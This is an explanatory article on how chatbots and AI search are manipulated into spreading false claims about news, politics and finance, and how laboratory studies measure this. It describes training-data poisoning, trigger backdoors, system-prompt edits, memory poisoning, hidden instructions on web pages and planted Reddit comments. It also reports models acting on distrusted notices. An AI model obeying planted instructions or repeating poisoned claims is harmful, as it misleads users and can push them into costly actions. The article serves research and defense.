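# Misinformation through manipulated AI answers in news, politics and finance

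## How an AI answer is put together and who can tamper with it

A manipulated AI answer is a false or slanted reply that someone deliberately caused a chatbot or AI search tool to give, by changing the model's training material, its instructions or the pages it reads. Such answers are one way misinformation, meaning any false claim in circulation, reaches people. Some people who manipulate answers are spreading disinformation, which is false content spread on purpose, while others are only advertising. The model is a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by predicting the next fragment of text from all the text before it.

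Many people now get information from the web through these tools. Google puts AI Overviews, short machine-written summaries, above its ordinary search results, and says more than 2 billion people see them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in the spring of 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Readers used to choose from a ranked list of results, but Google's model, Gemini, now does much of the choosing for them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes this shift for health searches.

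### Following one question

Suppose a customer of a small regional bank hears a rumour and types "Is this bank in trouble?" into an AI search tool. The reply depends on the model's training, the standing instructions of the company that runs the tool, any notes the tool keeps about the customer, the web pages it finds, the wording of the question, and the model's own drafting. Different people can alter each of these, and the money and effort required vary widely.

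Developers train a model months before anyone asks it a question, using an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, so in principle anyone who publishes online can contribute. Training-data poisoning means placing false or rigged text where a developer will use it to train a model. The publisher can't control which pages the developer collects or keeps, and a rumour that began this week is too recent to be included. The method therefore suits patient actors who can publish a lot of text, especially states. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of sites that recycles Kremlin claims, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Flooding the web with propaganda in this way, so that language models absorb it in training or retrieve it later, is called LLM grooming. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that rates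 news sites and sells AI developers a product to counter such claims, so independent tests of how well grooming works deserve extra weight.

The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation and that users normally do not see. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives every instruction a level of authority. Users and the developers who build on its models cannot override a small set of hard rules, but they can change a wider set of defaults. Tampering with a system prompt costs almost nothing, but it requires an employee's access or control of the product. One edit can reach every user at once. In 2025, for example, a changed system prompt caused Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

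Many assistants also keep a memory, a set of saved notes that carries over from one conversation to the next. Memory poisoning means planting a note there to bias later answers. An outsider needs the user's help to do this, but a single click can be enough. Microsoft (2026) described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Along with the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the site as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. One, from a financial blog, was meant to make the blog the assistant's go-to source on crypto and finance. A free plugin produces the button. These were attempts, and their success varied by assistant and over time. In several cases the researchers could no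 longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

Retrieval, the step in which the tool searches the web or a document store and gives the model what it finds, matters most for very recent news, such as a bank rumour. Anyone with a website can publish material for the tool to find, and setting one up can take as little as a domain name and an afternoon's work. Publishing false content so that an AI tool finds and repeats it is called retrieval poisoning. The page needs no hidden commands, and *PoisonedRAG* (2024) likewise distinguishes poisoning, which supplies false knowledge, from prompt injection, which supplies commands. One journalist's invented page about hot-dog eating was enough to fool popular chatbots. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, found that the French chatbot cited a fake news site for the story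 that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a Boeing 747 to convert into a "doomsday plane". The site was registered one day before it published the article.

Marketers also try to influence AI answers, mostly openly. Generative engine optimization means writing and placing web content so that AI tools cite or recommend it, and it ranges from ordinary marketing to deceit. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a startup, Profound, that helps brands use articles and social media posts to steer chatbots towards their products.

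Planted pages work best in a data void, a question on which so little reliable material exists that poor sources dominate the search results. Sadeghi gives the case of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media reported killed in a missile strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. Before the story, searches for the name had led only to an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. A small bank is more exposed to this problem than a large one, because the material about it may consist of its own website, a few local stories and recent posts by anyone, while a large bank has thousands of pages about it from regulators, newspapers and analysts.

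The customer writes the next part, which is the question. "Is this bank in trouble?" leaves open whether it is, while "Why is this bank collapsing?" presupposes a collapse and prompts the model to explain it.

In the last step, the model drafts the answer. Outsiders don't write any of this text, but the model can make mistakes on its own. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and had another LLM compare each one with the pages Google cited for it. They found no support for 11.0% of the claims. The cited pages contained evidence contradicting about 4% of all claims, and the text the researchers could collect did not address another 7%.

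### Why the model confuses information with orders

The model receives the system prompt, the saved notes, the question and the web pages as one continuous stream of text. Labels mark where each part begins and who supplied it, and developers train models not to obey commands inside a web page. Indirect prompt injection gets around that training with instructions, hidden in a page, document or link, that the model obeys as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and web pages as places where such instructions can be hidden.

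Older technologies had the same problem and solved it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the solution was a separate channel for the commands. For databases, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a properly built query can never treat a visitor's entry as a command. An LLM has no such barrier because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sentence from a stranger's web page feeds into that prediction just as the operator's sentences do. David C concludes that complete protection may never come.

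Some evidence for this comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity. When a passage's style and label disagreed, the classifier followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's request was classified as the user's even when it was labelled as outside content. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

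Engineers are still working on defenses. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's architecture so that it encodes data differently from instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that newer models are less vulnerable to crude commands, but that attackers have moved on to deception closer to a con artist's. According to the same article, detecting such text with a filter is as hard as detecting a lie.

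Even if the model could perfectly separate instructions from information, the bank's customer would still be poorly protected. A made-up news story about depositors queuing outside a branch contains no instructions, and the model is supposed to use pages like that as information.

### One source or fifty

The customer sees a paragraph or two in an even tone, with some links. Xu and colleagues counted a median of 8 references per Overview, with a range from 1 to 32. These links may look independent but all go back to one press release or forum post. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "evidence root" for the place where a source's support ultimately comes from, and treats several pages with the same root as redundant. Propagandists can produce redundant pages in bulk. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked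 Questions About Our Methodology*, the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim.

A reader of a ranked list can at least notice when every result comes from an obscure site, but a summary hides this. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found significantly less variety in AI results than in traditional ones.

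Researchers disagree on whether AI summaries cite less credible sources than ordinary search results do. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into credibility categories and found that AI search cited more low-credibility ones. Xu and colleagues used newer data and a finer measure, a continuous score from 0 to 1, and found the opposite. The pages that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page of ordinary results. But about 40% of the cited links had no score, and many of those led to social platforms, where anyone can post.

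Readers could check an answer by opening its links, but participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) admitted that they would not always take the time, even though they valued sources highly. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% without one. This correlation may partly reflect the kinds of question that trigger summaries. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot mostly assumed that it picks its information by popularity, a belief that makes it easy to mistake repetition for endorsement.

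### Four kinds of false answer

Most published figures on how often chatbots repeat falsehoods come from audits. An audit puts a fixed set of questions to a deployed AI product and grades the answers. A single percentage from an audit can cover four quite different events:

- **Manipulated answer:** someone planted material or changed instructions, and the answer is false or slanted because of it.
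- **Honest error:** nobody interfered, and the model misread a sound page or filled a gap with something plausible.
- **Answer to a leading question:** the user's wording assumed the falsehood, and the model went along.
- **Ordered propaganda:** the user asked for a false story to spread, and the model wrote it. This user is not deceived, though later readers may be.

The overall error rate in the Le Chat audit depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Blachez tested the chatbot on ten false claims about the war in Iran, using the three types of prompt in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true, and a "malign" prompt tries to get misinformation written. In English, Le Chat gave false information in reply to 1 of 10 innocent prompts, 6 of 10 leading prompts and 8 of 10 malign prompts. The headline reported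 the total, 15 of 30, as "half the time", which is five times the rate for innocent prompts and so should not be read as the risk of asking an honest question. Each of the three rates is also based on only ten answers, so one answer changes it by ten percentage points.

NewsGuard defends the mixture by pointing out that people arrive with assumptions and propagandists use chatbots, but that doesn't suggest real questions divide into equal thirds. If 90% were innocent, 9% leading and 1% malign (invented shares), the same results would average about 15%.

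NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) used the same three types of prompt (neutral, leading and malign) to arrive at its figure of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) also used them, and found 22 to 23% for the voice versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which complied with about half of the malign prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) left out malign prompts. Its reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and found that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

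Even when the question is neutral, an auditor often cannot tell whether a false answer comes from manipulation or an ordinary error unless the answer cites a planted source. Le Chat, for example, confirmed the Merz story in reply to a neutral prompt and cited the day-old fake site, so it is fair to conclude that the answer was manipulated.

### From planted claim to harm

For a planted falsehood to hurt anyone, someone has to ask a relevant question, the tool has to find the planted material, and the model has to repeat it without a warning. The reader then has to see that part of the answer, believe it and act on it. Each step presupposes all the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply (the bar means "given that"):

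P(harm) = P(asks) × P(found | asks) × P(repeated | found) × P(seen | repeated) × P(believed | seen) × P(acts | believed)

Here is the bank rumour with invented round numbers, starting from 10 million users of an AI search tool.

| Link | Invented chance | People left | Studies that measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the bank | 0.1% | 10,000 | Usage logs, surveys |
| Tool finds the planted page | 10% | 1,000 | Measurements of what tools retrieve and cite |
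| Model repeats it unflagged | 50% | 500 | Laboratory poisoning tests, audits |
| Reader sees the claim | 80% | 400 | Click and reading data, interviews |
| Reader believes it | 25% | 100 | Randomized experiments |
| Reader acts on it | 10% | 10 | Field experiments, transaction data, court records |

Ten people out of ten million act. A laboratory test that gives the model the planted page starts at the third row and would show a success rate of 50%. That figure is correct for that link, but the test doesn't measure the other five. If better-known outlets crowd the page out and the chance of finding it falls from 10% to 1%, one person acts.

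These probabilities can also rise together. A rumour prompts more people to ask when little reliable material has appeared, so the tool is also more likely to find the planted page. If 2% of users ask and the tool finds that page half the time, with the other numbers unchanged, 1,000 people act, which is enough to matter to a small bank.

Some steps in producing an AI answer are hard to separate in practice. NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The reply presented the story as a French magazine's reporting. It noted only in its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation had turned up, so the note could warn only people who read that far.

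Researchers have studied belief in AI answers more carefully. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults identical information, presented to some as AI output and to others as ordinary search results. People trusted it less when they thought an AI had produced it. Reference links raised their trust in the AI version, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Trusting an answer does not necessarily change a person's opinion. Persuasion experiments usually report opinion change in standard deviations (SD), which compare the size of the change with how widely people's views normally differ. In political persuasion, 0.03 SD is tiny and 0.4 SD is large.

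## Laboratory tests with false text in what the model reads

Researchers test indirect prompt injection and retrieval poisoning in closed set-ups, where they choose what the model reads and count how often its answer changes. Indirect prompt injection plants an instruction in that text, while retrieval poisoning plants only a false claim. Running these tests on the live web would mislead real people.

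### A page that gives orders

Someone who wants an AI tool to recommend a certain investment site can put an instruction to the tool on a web page, perhaps in white letters on a white background so that visitors don't notice it. When a user's question later leads the tool to that page, it reads the text regardless of colour, so the model receives the hidden instruction along with the visible text. If the model follows the instruction, the user gets the recommendation without seeing what prompted it.

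As a harmless demonstration, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a note on a personal website asking Bing to mention that Mark Riedl was an expert on time travel. According to Communications of the ACM, Microsoft's Copilot then included the claim in its answers.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. Using Bing Chat and some test applications built on GPT-4, the team showed that a stranger could carry out prompt injection remotely. Until then, most people had thought of it as something a user types into a chatbot. Bing Chat could summarise whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser, and invisible text on that page changed its behaviour. In some cases the model ran extra searches for evidence to support the planted claim, or showed only some of its sources.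 The team also warned that an instruction could copy itself into an assistant's saved notes, which is called memory poisoning. They demonstrated what was possible but did not report success rates.

### A page that only lies

In retrieval poisoning, the planted page must be similar enough to the question for the tool to retrieve it, and convincing enough to determine the answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, a team from Pennsylvania State University and the Illinois Institute of Technology measured these two conditions separately.

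Their system drew on a fixed store of documents. A program called a retriever turns the question and every stored passage into long lists of numbers, which come out close together when two texts are about the same thing. It scores each passage T against the question Q:

score(Q, T) = similarity(f(Q), f(T))

Here f is the step that produces the numbers. The retriever then gives the model the highest-scoring passages, five in the team's main tests.

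The team took 100 factual questions, such as who wrote a well-known theme tune, and chose a wrong answer for each. For every question, they planted five passages in a database of about 2.7 million passages. Part of each planted passage matched the question, and the rest stated the wrong answer as fact. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions. Seven other models gave it to between 88% and 97%.

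To work, a planted passage must be picked by the retriever and must lead the model to the wrong answer. Tests of the passages' separate parts show why both conditions matter. When the planted text only repeated the question, the retriever picked it every time, but the model gave the wrong answer in only 3% of cases. When the text contained only the false claim, the retriever picked 48% of the planted passages, and the model gave the wrong answer in 69% of cases. Planting an instruction that told the model what to answer succeeded 62% of the time, less often than the full false passages, partly because the retriever picked it less often.

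### One, two or three false passages out of five

The retriever passed on only five passages per question, and on average 96% of those were planted. Because the model read almost nothing but false text before giving its false answers, the 97% is not evidence that five pages can outweigh millions.

The team also controlled the mixture directly, which is closer to what happens on the web. Take the bank customer's question again, and suppose the tool retrieves five passages:

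- **One false:** the bank's accounts, a regulator's register, two local news stories and one invented post about blocked withdrawals. The success rate for this mixture was 48%.
- **Two false:** a second invented post replaces one of the news stories. The rate rises to 76%.
- **Three false:** only the accounts and the register are genuine. The rate is 84%.

The percentages come from the factual questions, so they are only illustrative for a bank. They suggest that the model neither followed the majority of passages, which would have protected it until the third false one, nor picked a passage at random, which would have given 20%, 40% and 60%. The planted passages probably had more influence because they answered the question directly, while genuine ones often only touched on it. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of these questions correctly.

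*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when false passages outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. That claim is too strong, since the method succeeded 48% of the time with one false passage in five. But it does apply to the headline figure, which comes from a test where most of the retrieved text was planted.

To get from these rates to a risk for the customer, one has to know how often each mixture occurs:

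P(false answer) = Σ P(n false passages retrieved) × P(false answer | n)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of searches returned no planted passage, 15% returned one and 5% returned two. The result would be 0.15 × 48% + 0.05 × 76%, or 11%.

### Newer models and better forgeries

PaLM 2 is long obsolete, and later models can search several times, open pages and compare them. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether this helps them resist false text. They generated four small internets about invented people, companies and court cases, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, and wrote 587 questions about them. They dropped any question that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, could usually answer without searching, so the models had to rely on what they read. In half of the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results.

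That single article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and three other OpenAI models had similar drops. The true articles were still available, and the models had up to 100 rounds to find them. Comparing articles would have exposed the fake, since the true facts appeared in several and the false ones typically in just one. But the models rarely searched further, and they reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

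An invented world is a hard test because the model has no earlier knowledge to check the false article against. The test is more like a data void or a fresh rumour than a question about a well-known fact such as the boiling point of water.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied forged evidence in *The Facade of Truth*. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on genuine news articles in eight fields, including health, technology and sport. A third were plainly false, a third mixed truth with invention, and a third stayed close to the original story but distorted its conclusion. GPT-4.1 then wrote supporting evidence, acting as a planner that drafted it, a reviewer that looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a refiner that rewrote the text to remove them. Human experts judged 89.5% of the finished evidence credible.

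The researchers asked seven models, counting one that they ran both with and without its reasoning mode, to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5's average rating for the subtle distortions was 1.94 without evidence. The planner's first drafts of fabricated evidence lowered it slightly, to 1.72. Drafts rewritten once raised it to 3.57, moving the model from disbelief to belief, and drafts rewritten three times raised it to 3.91.

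Wan and colleagues report an average rise of 93.0% in belief scores. The scores themselves are more informative than this percentage, because on a scale that starts at 1, a move from 1 to 2 counts as a doubling even though the model still rejects the claim. GPT-5's score for plainly false claims rose from 1.19 to 2.86, still just on the sceptical side of the midpoint. It was also swayed less on health than on sport, with average scores for subtle distortions reaching 3.21 and 4.08 respectively.

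The attack needs little material. One polished piece of evidence raised GPT-5's scores by 85.4%, and each further piece added less. This fits Shah and Ozgur's single-article result and suggests that quality can substitute for the mass repetition that propaganda networks rely on.

A better model didn't give much protection either. On the subtle distortions, GPT-5 ended at 3.91, barely below the 4.07 of GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several years older. Qwen-turbo, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ended at 4.05 with its reasoning mode on and 3.36 with it off. Wan and colleagues suspect that a reasoning model builds on the premises it receives instead of checking them, though they compared the two modes in only one model.

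The false evidence also changed the models' advice. The team asked the models 800 questions, such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?", with and without the false evidence. GPT-5 changed 29% of its suggestions and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6%. Cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, often changed to advice to act at once. Both figures count changes of any kind, so the share that became harmful may be lower.

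To test the method on claims they had not invented, the researchers took false claims from 16 collections of real misinformation and wrote new evidence for them. GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.65 to 3.14.

### Acting on a message the model distrusts

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low credibility rating is a safeguard when an assistant can act as well as answer. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments, and 117 concerned schedules, places or procedures. The model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, and it had simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars.

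The models often rated a notice low and then followed it. Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest model in any of these tests, carried out the harmful action for 27% of the false notices it had rated 3 or lower. Four smaller open models did so for 63% to 99% of theirs. Gemini refused every request for a password or payment, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, which it had rated 1.7 on average.

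The user's request accounts for much of this. When the user simply forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. For distrusted notices, the rate dropped from 67% to 27%. Actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. By contrast, adding obvious signs of a scam to the notices lowered credibility ratings by almost a point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

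The models also had no way to check some of the notices, such as one saying that a fictional organisation had moved a meeting. An assistant that refused all such requests would be useless. The result is more worrying for payments, but the newest model did well there.

When Kanaan and colleagues did not first ask models to rate a message's credibility, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and from 29% to 48% for Gemini. Asking for a rating apparently makes harmful actions less likely. Users rarely do this, so tests that begin with a rating may make models look safer than they are in everyday use.

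The team repeated the test with 204 real attacks, about half of them fraudulent text messages, to see whether the findings depended on using invented notices. The rates of harmful action did not differ significantly between the real attacks and the invented notices.

### Thirteen words in a forum thread

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that a short Reddit comment could steer AI search. The reports were based on *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech. They studied deep-research agents, which are AI tools that break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations.

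A manipulator can't predict an agent's many searches, but Zhang and colleagues found that these searches often lead to the same few pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cryptocurrency, through three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. On nearly every topic, at least one such page came up for several different questions. A manipulator can therefore add a comment to a thread that the agents already use, without having to get a new page noticed.

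The researchers' software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and added about 13 words to the short preview of one frequently used page. The researchers posted nothing online. The words were a recommendation for something that doesn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. One of the agent's reports listed Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants, described it as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread whose preview had been altered.

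| System | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented product, once retrieved | Named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's summary gives the middle set of figures, 38–51%. The planted recommendation appeared in 22–37% of all reports, which is the better measure of how often a user would encounter it.

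Results varied widely by topic. The attack often succeeded in promoting invented alternatives to a roadside assistance club, and in STORM every report that retrieved the altered page named the fake. It was much less successful with an invented cryptocurrency investment, which was named in 0% to 30% of cases once the altered page was retrieved. Zhang and colleagues guess that the model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown coin. For weight-loss supplements, the agents hardly ever returned to the same public thread, so the attack had little chance to work. These differences are rough because each topic had only about 16 questions.

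The team also tried giving the agents whole Reddit threads instead of previews, with about 130 planted words at the end. These words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. The invented product still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports, though here the researchers altered three pages per topic.

After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already targeting them in this way and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from such forums through Co-STORM. In 10% of cases, Co-STORM's report named a compound that doesn't exist.

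404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described the agents as the kind that power ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the tests did not attack either product. The tests used open systems that wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For the commercial tools, the researchers could only count citations. Sites open to public posting supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) in OpenAI's equivalent. On this evidence, Google's tool is exposed to the method, while OpenAI's may largely avoid it.

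### What defenses cost

**Separating instructions from content**, through training or a new architecture such as *ASIDE*, addresses only indirect prompt injection. Another approach to hidden instructions deletes pieces of the text in turn and checks what is left for signs of manipulation. Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard, who helped develop this method, told Communications of the ACM that it doesn't yet scale well.

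Filters for suspicious text do poorly against fluent falsehoods. A common method measures how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that an attack will look garbled. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted comments were more predictable than what real people write, so such a filter would tend to delete genuine comments and keep the fakes. Having a second model check every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it checked only pages from public forums.

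**Source weighting** means giving some sites less influence, or none. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight public platforms in Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and an automatic quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The measured loss was small, but the researchers argue, plausibly, that such scores don't capture the loss of first-hand experience, which is often what a person asking about a difficult subscription wants. Blocking public platforms also doesn't protect against an article planted on an ordinary website.

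**Cross-checking** means reading more sources and comparing them. *PoisonedRAG* raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 50, so that only about a tenth were false. On one set of questions the attack still succeeded 41% of the time, and the longer input made each answer more expensive. Removing identical passages had no effect because each planted text was worded differently. Shah and Ozgur's models had all the sources they needed but didn't compare them, so access to more pages is not enough for cross-checking.

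**Warnings** can lower a model's ratings of false claims. Wan and colleagues had a second model describe the likely intent behind each piece of evidence before the main model read it. When GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions, GPT-5's rating of the subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81. When Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, wrote them, the rating fell only to 3.51. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have made it unusually good at spotting the pattern. All 4,800 claims were false, so the experiment can't show how often such warnings would lower the ratings of true claims.

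Kanaan and colleagues did measure that drawback. They gave the models a general warning about misleading messages, then tested them on false and genuine notices.

| Model | Acts on false notices | After a warning | Acts on genuine notices | After a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
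| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

For Gemini, the warning stopped most harmful actions but also nearly half of the legitimate ones. Its usefulness depends on how common false notices are. If 1 notice in 100 were false (a hypothetical share), then for every 10,000 notices the warning would prevent about 22 harmful actions and block about 4,060 legitimate ones, or about 185 for each harmful action prevented. That might be acceptable for bank transfers, but few people would keep using an assistant that ignored nearly half their calendar changes.

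Adding examples of misleading messages to the warning gave no further protection, but extra training worked better. The team trained Llama and the smaller Gemma model to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on the 204 real attacks. With the credibility question first, Llama's harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 27.3%, and it still completed 96.6% of genuine requests. Gemma's harmful actions fell from 86.8% to 15.5%, but it also completed fewer genuine requests, down from 97.5% to 83.9%. Without the credibility question, Llama still acted on 70.9% of the attacks, and its results varied a lot between training runs.

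### Getting the page retrieved

Most of these tests leave out the hardest part of a manipulator's work, which is getting the false text in front of the model. Wan and colleagues gave the models the false evidence, and Kanaan's simulated users supplied the false notices. Shah and Ozgur placed their article at the top of the search results, a position for which a real publisher would have to compete with others who spend heavily on it. The *PoisonedRAG* team did have to get its text selected by a retriever, but that retriever ranked passages by similarity alone. Web search engines also use other signals, such as a site's reputation.

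Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring this step, since a planted comment had no effect unless the agent's own search brought up the page. But their set-up favoured the manipulator in two ways. They chose the target pages based on what the agents had already retrieved for the same questions, which an outsider would have to estimate from their own searches. And in the main test, the planted words always appeared in the search preview of about 25 words, whereas in practice the search engine chooses the preview text and may well choose other words. The test with whole threads avoids that assumption, but Reddit blocks the simple page requests that the three systems normally use, so the researchers had to fetch the threads from an archive.

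The comment would also have to stay online long enough for a search engine to index it, and none of these studies measured how long that takes. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"; Antipov, 2026) reports that Reddit responded to the Cornell findings by saying it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns, and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to confirm that they are human. But thirteen words in an ordinary-looking comment are harder to spot than a long advertisement. Moderators can also miss far larger fabrications. Zhang and colleagues mention a single editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, which went unnoticed for more than ten years.

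## Laboratory tests with false training data and hidden instructions

Poisoned training data and hostile system prompts change a model's behaviour before the user asks anything, so the manipulator doesn't have to rely on a search finding a planted web page. Researchers have tested both methods, and have also studied what happened when a propaganda site began using a language model to write its articles.

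### How repetition changes an answer

During training, a model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. This happens whether the text is true or false. Each time the model is trained on the sentence "The capital of France is Marseille", "Marseille" becomes a little more likely after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" a little less likely.

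Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tracked this competition between two answers with a simple measure:

preference = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

The preference is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when the reverse holds. If the model gives Paris a probability of 60% and Marseille 10%, the preference is log 6, or about 1.8.

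The team continued training small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on statements about 52 subjects, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate was 27–33% when half the statements were false, and it passed 55% when 90% or more were false. The paper's summary gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which overstates the effect of an even mixture. The false answer mostly replaced the true one, often abruptly after a long stretch with no change, and the models did not become noticeably more hesitant.

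These models were trained only on statements about the chosen facts, so 10% means one in ten statements about a fact, not a tenth of the web. On a well-known subject, a propagandist would need to publish one false statement for every nine true ones to reach even that level, which had little effect. A few pages could be the majority on a subject that hardly anyone has written about. With equal exposure, though, common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so obscure facts were not inherently easier to overwrite.

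### What 250 documents did

The best-known result on training-data poisoning concerns backdoors, not changed beliefs. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary testing is likely to miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A changed belief needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

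In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used poisoned training documents to plant a backdoor in language models. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but did not learn any false claim.

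The attack worked on models of every size with 250 such documents, even though the largest models also read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Researchers had mostly assumed before this that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

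The team also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. By poisoning later-stage training, they got models to comply with harmful requests that the models would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. But further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors planted early survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

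Such a small number of documents is probably enough because a made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text counteracts them. A claim that a bank is insolvent has to compete with all the other training text about that bank, so the figure of 250 cannot be applied to false beliefs. Even a successful trigger would be of little use against the bank's customers, who would have no reason to type it.

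### False medical articles

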